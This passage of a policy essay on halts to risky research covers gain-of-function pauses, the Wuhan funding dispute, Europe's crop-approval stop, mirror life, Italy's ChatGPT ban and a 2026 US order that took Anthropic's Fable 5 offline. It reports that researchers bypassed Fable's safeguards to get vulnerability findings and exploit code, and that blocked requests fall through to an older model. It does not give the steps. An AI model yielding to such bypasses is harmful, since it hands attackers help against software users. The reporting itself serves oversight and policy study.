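Suppose a laboratory has six precautions and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all six fail one time in a million. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a worker mislabels a dangerous sample as harmless and sends it to an ordinary laboratory. That mistake bypasses all six precautions, so the overall chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000, however good the equipment is. The CDC's contaminated flu sample in 2014 was a mistake of this kind, although it did not infect anyone.

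The chance of further spread is also uncertain. After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Only the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory, and officials contained them after nine cases and one death. Flu would be harder to contain because people can pass it on before they feel ill. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many scientists suspect people reintroduced it, perhaps through a vaccine that was not weakened enough.

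Fouchier's estimate seems far too low to account for ordinary human error. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more plausible for an average laboratory, but their 0.2% infection rate comes from a handful of infections, most of them bacterial. The true risk at the few laboratories that do this work could be well below their range.

If the 2014 pause stopped 11 projects for 38 months, it prevented about 35 project-years of work. If each is roughly equivalent to a laboratory-year with a virus capable of causing a pandemic, the pause prevented a 0.35% to 3.5% chance of a pandemic by Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower and upper estimates, or about a one-in-a-billion chance by Fouchier's. The first range would justify losing a good deal of useful research, but Fouchier's figure almost none.

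Even the higher figures overstate the lasting benefit, because not every halted project involved such a virus and some of the work was only delayed. The review panel later approved new experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, so the pause only postponed the risk from their work, though the new experiments were more closely supervised.

### Did the 2014 pause send work to Wuhan?

The timing of the main grant is inconsistent with some critics' claim that the pause pushed American gain-of-function research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with the institute, began on 1 June 2014, four and a half months before the pause. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the institute over five years. Wuhan scientists had also been collecting bat coronaviruses for about a decade, partly with Chinese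 government money.

The pause could have moved particular experiments to Wuhan after October 2014. The best-known American laboratory working with the Wuhan scientists, at the University of North Carolina, had less reason to send work away because the NIH let its main study with them continue. The main official inquiries did not identify any project that stopped in the United States and resumed in Wuhan because of the pause, though they focused mostly on oversight and the origin of COVID-19.

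Government reviews later found weak supervision of one project that the NIH had allowed during the pause. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to make hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew much faster than the original virus. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a result that should have led to further review. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. The department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

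The United States funded work in Wuhan that was close to what the pause covered, because officials decided the pause did not apply to it. This was a failure to define the pause clearly and supervise the work, rather than a case of displacement. If any halted work did move to Wuhan, it probably became more dangerous. Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan coronavirus group, told *Science* in 2020 that the group did some of its coronavirus research at biosafety level 2, which requires fewer precautions than the level 3 laboratories American researchers used for comparable experiments.

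Officials still disagree about whether the NIH funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan laboratory, and much of the argument is about which definition to use. Bhattacharya, quoted in Rational Ground's *If You Opened Pandora's Box, What Do You Do?*, said that Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious-disease institute, had funded such research there. Fauci had denied this to Congress in 2021. Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's second-ranking official, told Congress in 2024 that the agency had funded it in the generic sense of the term, but not the kind covered by the special rules.

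### The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question

Knowing how Covid-19 began would not establish whether the pause moved work to Wuhan. A laboratory leak there could have come from the institute's own programme, and if the virus had a natural origin, halted work could still have moved there without causing an accident.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most that have taken a side have low confidence in their conclusion. The CIA moved towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. A House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the likely cause. In June 2025, the World Health Organization's expert group said the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information the group requested.

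The dispute continued into late 2026. On 18 November, Bhattacharya asked the journal's publisher to investigate who had written an influential 2020 paper arguing for a natural origin. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), a columnist replied that nobody had refuted the paper's conclusion and that no scientific evidence of a leak had emerged. The evidence for spread at a Wuhan animal market is considerable, but nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. Nor has anyone shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before people began falling ill.

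In 2021 the NIH said that the viruses in the EcoHealth experiments it had funded were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show what else the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying.

### More places for the work to go

Researchers who want to move gain-of-function work abroad now have more laboratories to choose from. Global BioLabs, a project at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 59 laboratories with the highest level of containment in 2021, including those under construction or planned. By 2023 the count was 69, in 27 countries. This increase is not evidence that work moved abroad, because some of it may reflect better counting and the pandemic gave governments their own reasons to build. The count is also an indirect measure, because researchers do most gain-of-function work on flu and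 coronaviruses one containment level lower.

A new laboratory also needs trained staff and steady funding to be safe. The 2026 policy could limit American support for riskier sites, since it counts laboratory construction as research funding. But it could also end collaborations that help foreign scientists learn safer methods and American officials find out what a laboratory is doing. Without that contact, a project that continues with local money might become more dangerous.

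National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a rule proposed in October 2026 that would bar Americans from certain transactions with foreign developers of listed biotechnologies. The list includes using biological systems to enhance some dangerous agents and toxins. By limiting private American funding abroad, the rule would close part of the gap left by the July policy, but it would not affect privately funded research inside the United States.

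Two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026 to prohibit exports of certain technology for genetically modifying pathogens and giving them new properties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). This could make it harder for the methods to move from China to a third country, but laboratories in China could still use them.

### What stricter rules did to research output

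Better evidence on how much pathogen rules hinder research comes from an earlier change in American law. After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, and people who handled the pathogens had to pass security checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with papers on a bacterium that the laws did not cover.

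The number of papers and authors in Ebola and anthrax research grew after 2002, and new researchers kept entering both fields. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, although foreign collaboration declined in part of the anthrax research. Overall, the rules had not driven scientists out of the field, contrary to what some had feared.

But each paper cost two to five times as much, so a fixed budget would have paid for only a half to a fifth as many. Output rose because the government spent far more on defence against biological attacks after 2001. The extra money probably explains some of the higher cost too, since laboratories spent it on buildings and equipment that took years to lead to papers.

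This makes the study an imperfect guide to the 2026 policy, which prohibits some research and brings no comparable increase in funding. It still suggests that the ASM and other critics should measure how much useful work each dollar produces, not just count scientists or papers. The study also doesn't measure safety, because a paper counts the same whether or not the research involved an accident.

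### Records that would settle the matter

To find out where halted work went, researchers would need the same kinds of evidence as in the stem-cell case, starting with a complete list of the projects affected in 2014 and 2025 and the dates each stopped and resumed. For Wuhan, the most useful record would be a dated list of experiments and their funders. Laboratory notebooks, freezer inventories and staff health records would help more in investigating the origin of COVID-19.

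The 2026 policy requires annual reports on research with other funders, which could show whether some work has moved to those funders within the United States. But the agencies may treat the details as confidential business information, and laboratories without federal money do not have to report. A rise in private projects would therefore be informative, but a low count would not rule out a move to laboratories that the reports do not cover.

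To settle the safety dispute, researchers would need a full count of accidents and near misses, along with the hours worked at each containment level. NIH-funded institutions already report significant accidents in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH (2026) proposed in August to extend the rules to other biological hazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. The proposal would make every incident at the two highest containment levels reportable.

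Accident reports alone would not show the accident rate. If reports doubled after the new rules began, laboratories might have become more dangerous, done more work or reported a larger share of their accidents. Even with good records, about 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection would be needed to show with 95% confidence that the infection rate was below the 0.2% per laboratory-year that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Fouchier's figure is far too small to test by counting accidents, but near misses could show how often his precautions fail together.

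## What halts leave behind: how they end and who copies them

A halt can affect decisions long after the original work has resumed or died out. Judges may rule on it, officials learn from how it ended, and people in other fields copy it. For example, some supporters of an early halt to creating mirror organisms, which nobody can yet make, cite a pause from the 1970s as their model. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for that work.

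### Europe's undeclared stop on new crops

Genetically modified crops are relevant here because of a trade ruling on whether a government can stop deciding applications. They are not a standard dual-use case, because critics mostly feared harm from growing and eating them as intended.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Of the twelve member states that declared their position in June 1999, five said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing genetically modified products. The United States and Canada brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, and Argentina joined them. The EU denied that it had a moratorium on approvals.

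A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that there had been a moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. The gap in approvals lasted longer, but the panel only considered events up to its own creation. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it affected every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it.

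The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel found that the general stop broke this rule. But it treated the stop as a decision about procedure, not as a health measure, so the EU did not have to justify it with a risk assessment.

Some member states had also openly banned particular crops. These bans were health measures, and WTO (2006) reports that none was based on an adequate risk assessment. The agreement allows provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel thought there was enough to assess these crops. The undeclared stop therefore faced an easier legal test than the open bans, although it still failed.

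The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. According to IELP Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel also did not examine whether they were like conventional crops or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It declined to settle whether the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before they have proof, is part of general international law. According to a trade-press report carried by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel thought it could decide the case without answering that question.

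The EU had been approving crops again for more than two years by the time of the ruling. The case suggests that a government has a stronger legal position if it assesses and rejects a product than if it never answers the application. The case is much less relevant to research halts, because a foreign exporter has little to complain about when a government stops an experiment in its own laboratories.

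According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also told the panel that Europe's example had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in these crops and impede research on them. The United States was a party to the dispute. Even if its claim was right, a country that sells food to Europe has a commercial reason to avoid crops that Europe will not approve, whether or not it shares Europe's worries.

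### How halts end

The European halt ended after the EU adopted its labelling and tracing rules. Most of the other halts ended differently, and several ended without anyone resolving the original concern.

| Halt | Type of ending | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | A rival resumed | The Soviet Union went back to testing before negotiators had agreed a treaty |
| US nuclear tests, from 1992 | Lapse into permanence | A nine-month pause has lasted 34 years |
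| Biological weapons, from 1972 | A rival's secret breach | The Soviet Union expanded its programme, but the American halt continued |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Successor rule | Federal guidelines followed the scientists' pause |
| US reprocessing, 1976–81 | Change of government | President Reagan lifted the halt, but no commercial plant opened |
| European crop approvals, 1998–2004 | Successor rule | Approvals resumed under new labelling and tracing rules |
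| US stem-cell funding, 2001–09 | Change of government | President Obama removed the limit |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Successor rule | A panel began reviewing projects case by case |
| Gain-of-function funding, from 2025 | Successor rule, not yet in full effect | The 2026 policy prohibits some work, and the rest waits for guidance and a review body |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Exit condition met | The regulator restored the service after OpenAI made changes it had demanded |

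A successor rule is an attractive way to end a halt because officials can write one, whereas nobody can promise a reassuring scientific finding. But the halt may then end as soon as the rule is issued, even if the rule is poor, or drag on because the rule is late. Reason (2025) reported in September that officials had missed their deadlines for the policy that was to replace the gain-of-function suspension. Researchers had to wait longer, though nobody was learning anything about the risk in the meantime.

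Researchers usually fear that a temporary halt will become permanent, as the American pause on nuclear testing did. In 1992 Congress stopped tests for nine months, allowed a small number afterwards, and prohibited all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India tested in 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but the United States did not resume. People who oppose nuclear weapons see this as a success, so whether permanence is a failure depends on whether the halted work was worth doing.

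People worried about safety have the opposite fear, that a government will lift a halt before it has achieved its purpose. The testing moratorium of 1958–61 ended that way. So did President Carter's reprocessing halt, since separated plutonium was as useful for bombs in 1981 as it had been in 1976, and the stem-cell limit, since President Bush's objection to destroying embryos applied as much in 2009 as in 2001. Neither the reprocessing halt nor the stem-cell limit had an exit condition, and both ended under a president from the other party, as the design view predicts. But the current pause on nuclear testing has survived several changes of party, even after its legal basis disappeared. Low demand for new warheads probably did more to preserve it than the wording of the law.

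The 2014 funding pause illustrates both fears. Virologists with harmless projects waited more than three years, and critics of the research got a review system that examined very few projects.

### What later scientists copied from Asilomar

The recombinant DNA pause, best known by the name of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, has become a standard model for scientists who worry about their own field. One of the first prominent attempts to copy it concerned human germline editing, the changing of genes in an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

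Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, met with other scientists and lawyers in Napa, California, in January 2015. The group urged researchers to hold off on germline editing in patients. Baltimore had kept the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda at Asilomar, but in December 2015 he chaired an international summit on it. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

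In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He later went to prison. In March 2019, scientists including Berg asked governments to declare a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, on using embryo editing to make babies.

The scientists had copied the meeting and the public statement, but they had no equivalent of the NIH, which funded much of the field in the 1970s and turned the Asilomar recommendations into binding conditions within about 16 months. No single funder had that power over fertility clinics around the world. The condition for ending the halt was also vaguer. Biologists can agree on how to contain a bacterium, but nobody had said how to tell when society agreed about edited babies, or who would decide.

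In the United States, Congress supplied some of the missing legal force in December 2015, when it used a one-year spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving edited embryos. It then renewed the clause year after year. A temporary halt can also become lasting this way, because legislators can renew a clause in a large spending bill without debating it again.

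AI researchers copied both the name and the location of the Asilomar conference. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there that produced 23 principles for AI, on topics such as safety, shared benefits and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. But the principles included no request to postpone a particular experiment and no equivalent of the NIH's containment levels.

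The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the 1974 original because it named a threshold and a time limit. However, the biologists who signed in 1974 were asking themselves to wait, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. Their companies also relied on private money, so no government funder could make a pause a condition of funding.

### Halting mirror life before it exists

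Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would reverse all of these molecules. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a *Science* paper with 38 authors, that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Several of them had previously hoped to do so. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation had supported such work with two grants in 2019 worth nearly $4 million.

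Their concern begins with the immune system, which recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies in animals, so the body might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. A mirror bacterium would have less to eat, but *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and enough of these exist in nature and inside animals to support common bacteria. It might therefore spread through the environment and kill many kinds of plants and animals, including people.

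Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues thought this safeguard might fail through evolution or human error, and that someone could remove it fairly easily once the bacterium existed.

They proposed banning research aimed at making mirror bacteria, as well as two earlier steps: making a complete mirror genome and making enough mirror proteins to build a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and wanted most synthetic cell research to continue. Like the 1974 letter, the proposal is fairly specific about what to stop.

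The proposed halt on creating mirror life would end only with "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers can gather some of that evidence safely by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that nobody can confirm some of the feared effects, such as uncontrolled spread, without making the organism. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) carries a correction saying that the scientists had called for a halt, not a ban, though an exit condition this demanding might make the two hard to tell apart in practice.

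Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and later that year in Paris, Manchester and Washington. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on how to govern it. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. Another meeting followed in Singapore in September 2026, but no international law prohibits the work.

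The July 2026 policy made the United States an early example of a government halt on mirror life. The policy mentions mirror life only in a footnote, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, so an American scientist could design a mirror bacterium on a computer unless the project involved a country or institution of concern. The footnote also omits the two earlier steps that Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent, so reviewers would have to decide whether the policy's general definitions cover them. Wain-Hobson welcomed the footnote and urged Europeans to follow the American policy.

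### Is a ban premature?

The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks the danger is too distant to justify stopping basic research. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that his group had taken nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group had been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, and was still years away. Researchers could not yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He argued that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium, many other fields would need one too.

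He also doubts part of the biological argument. Some of the sugar chains in a bacterium are less uniform in handedness than its proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than a mirror protein does alone. Mirror molecules could also be valuable, because the body breaks down mirror drugs slowly and mirror enzymes might degrade plastic for longer than natural ones.

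Zhu agrees that scientists should not create dangerous organisms, and Adamala and colleagues want most work on mirror molecules to continue. They disagree mainly about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome is a difficult case because it could greatly speed up the search for mirror drugs but would also be an important part of a mirror cell.

Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead of an immediate halt. He argues that governments would still have time to write rules after someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. This resembles Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct as they learn more. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject that approach for mirror life in their RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026). They expect few reliable early warnings and think containment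 might already be too late after the first successful experiment.

The checkpoint looked closer in 2026, when researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times article, whose authors co-hosted the Singapore meeting, says that SpudCell is neither a mirror cell nor truly alive. It probably falls short of Zhu's checkpoint, but Zhu did not say how many generations a cell must survive to count. A checkpoint would need that kind of definition before anyone reached it, because researchers who were close would have an interest in how it was defined.

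Zhu's strongest point is that if mirror life is decades away, an early halt could discourage useful research long before it prevents anything. A narrow halt discourages less of that research. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) adds that mirror bacteria appear to have little value, unlike nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. A government that believes the warning therefore has little reason to race to build mirror bacteria.

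A government that doubts the warning, or expects to control the organism as a weapon, might still try to make mirror life. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to make it, even if it suspects someone else is doing so. They think secrecy would create mistrust, as the American deception campaign about biological weapons may have done in the 1960s.

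Mirror life will not quickly show whether early halts work. If nobody makes a mirror bacterium in the next ten years, the halt may have worked, or the task may have been too hard. It would be more informative to watch for earlier signs, such as whether laboratories that can make large mirror proteins stop short of making a full set, and whether private funders pay for work that governments refuse to support.

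## Two orders that took AI systems offline: Italy in 2023, the United States in 2026

In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers, most of whom lost access for 19 days. Both orders stopped people from using finished AI systems but did not stop the companies from training new ones, so they are better evidence of how users respond to a halt than of how developers would.

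### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Italian authority announced its order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the block began the next day. The authority acted to protect privacy, not to prevent a catastrophe, because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing huge amounts of personal data to train its models. It let ChatGPT return in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

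The complaint was partly about training, but the order did not undo the training OpenAI had already done. OpenAI kept its model and went on offering it in other countries. The order mainly gave the authority leverage, because OpenAI could not openly serve Italian users until it dealt with the complaint.

Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every change to a public project. They used these records to compare Italian users with users in nearby countries where ChatGPT was still available.

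Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the order and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of these users' activity did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, and each had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, so the drop amounts to roughly two dozen missing releases.

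The economists later replaced that paper with a larger one that did not repeat the finding. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant change in the Italians' overall output. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, which rules out a collapse. Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and tasks, but the evidence for this weakens after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

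Less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some recorded work in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with wrong answers, or just distracting them. An earlier study that the economists cite found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Programmers now have much better tools, so none of these figures would predict the effect of a similar ban today.

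*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of software developers, estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% right after the ban began. The two studies' findings conflict on how the halt affected programmers, and neither study measured whether it protected anyone's privacy.

### How Italians got around the block

A small effect on output could mean that ChatGPT did not help programmers much in 2023, or that they switched to another tool or got around the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout the ban, and anyone could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

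Italians' interest in VPNs, which offered a way round the ban, rose on Google after it began. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the other EU countries to estimate what that interest would have been without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the actual level was 52 points above their estimate, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the working week. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in searches, which returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

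Searches show only that people were interested in VPNs, and the economists had no daily figures for VPN use. They did have figures for Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Ordinary Tor use in Italy hardly changed, but use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to recognise, rose by about 9% that week. Many employers prohibit these tools on their networks, so people probably used them more at home.

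The leakage share therefore remains unknown, though it was clearly above zero. The relative hazard of the use that moved was probably close to 1, because people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still typed the same personal information into it. Evasion did little to weaken the authority's main achievement, which was making OpenAI respond, because OpenAI still wanted its ordinary Italian customers back.

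### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do.

The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it required only an end to access by foreign nationals, not a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

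The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality. If companies introduce such checks, the next order of this kind could be much narrower. A narrower order would disrupt Americans less, which might make a government more willing to issue one.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

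Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. The company thought that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

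Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model tested could produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. If the results are correct, an attacker could have obtained this particular help elsewhere throughout the shutdown.

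Suppose that 90% of such misuse moved to other models that were just as useful for it (S = 0.9, h = 1), and that defenders lost protection equal to 10% of the original risk. The break-even sum would then be 1, and the order would not have reduced risk overall. Defenders did lose some protection, because the partners who used Mythos to secure software also lost access to it.

The government may have feared something worse than the tasks in the report. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only the safeguards keep Fable from doing the same. A bypass that works on a harmless task might be a first step towards one that works on a dangerous task. Those abilities had no equal substitute, so h would have been well below 1, which makes a short shutdown easier to defend. Anthropic said the technique had not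 exposed any of those abilities, but officials who had just heard of the technique could not have been sure.

### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos again |
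| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

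Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Someone using the technique may therefore still get an answer from the older model.

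The other commitments could matter more in the long run. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and to set aside computing power for government testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. Under their draft, severity depends on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. If the government and the company had had an agreed scale in June, they would at least have been arguing over the same criteria.

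### Where the customers went

Anthropic gave no figures in either of its statements for how many customers switched to rival companies, open-weight models or foreign suppliers. Many probably went back to what they had been using a week earlier, because the new models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older ones still worked. A shutdown after a year, when companies had built products around Fable, would have given them more reason to switch.

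Even good figures would be difficult to interpret, because every country lost Fable on the same day in 2026. In 2023, economists could compare Italians, who lost ChatGPT, with Austrians, who kept it. For Fable, a researcher could instead compare companies that had adopted it in its first three days with similar companies that had not, and look at what each bought over the following months. Contracts would be more informative than daily traffic. If a foreign bank kept using Claude in July but signed a second contract with a non-American supplier, that would be a sign of slow displacement that a count of users during the shutdown would miss.

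The statements also don't cover how allied governments reacted. Those governments had a direct interest because the directive made no distinction between allies and rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the directive, as Anthropic described it, would have shut out the institute's foreign staff.

### Voluntary testing or licensing?

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials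 to choose those partners.

The order describes all this as voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an early reading from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, therefore saw the order as a timid step that asked even less of companies than a previous draft.

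The June directive changed how people interpreted the order. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

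In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his account, the government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and in practice decides when the public can use a model. Any company thinking of refusing has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also worries that a president could use such power against companies he dislikes, and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter.

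In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion as the president's opponents. The disclaimer in the executive order does little to reassure companies, because it limits only the section it appears in, and the directive rested on export law.

Still, the argument rests on the actions of two companies in one month. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it wanted good relations with the government or had its own doubts about GPT-5.6, although Altman's remark suggests it would have preferred to go ahead. The clearest test would be a developer releasing a covered model without first offering it to the government. If officials did nothing, the system would be voluntary.

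Outsiders cannot compare the practice with the rules, because the rules are secret. Officials met their deadline at the start of August, but they would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. By then the White House had also turned to company self-policing through its September accord. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set the first dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

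Testing a model before release has a clear advantage over recalling it, because nobody depends on it yet. But such a test might not have prevented the events of June. Anthropic says the American government, the British institute and others together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the Amazon researchers still found their technique.

### Would a halt on training go the same way?

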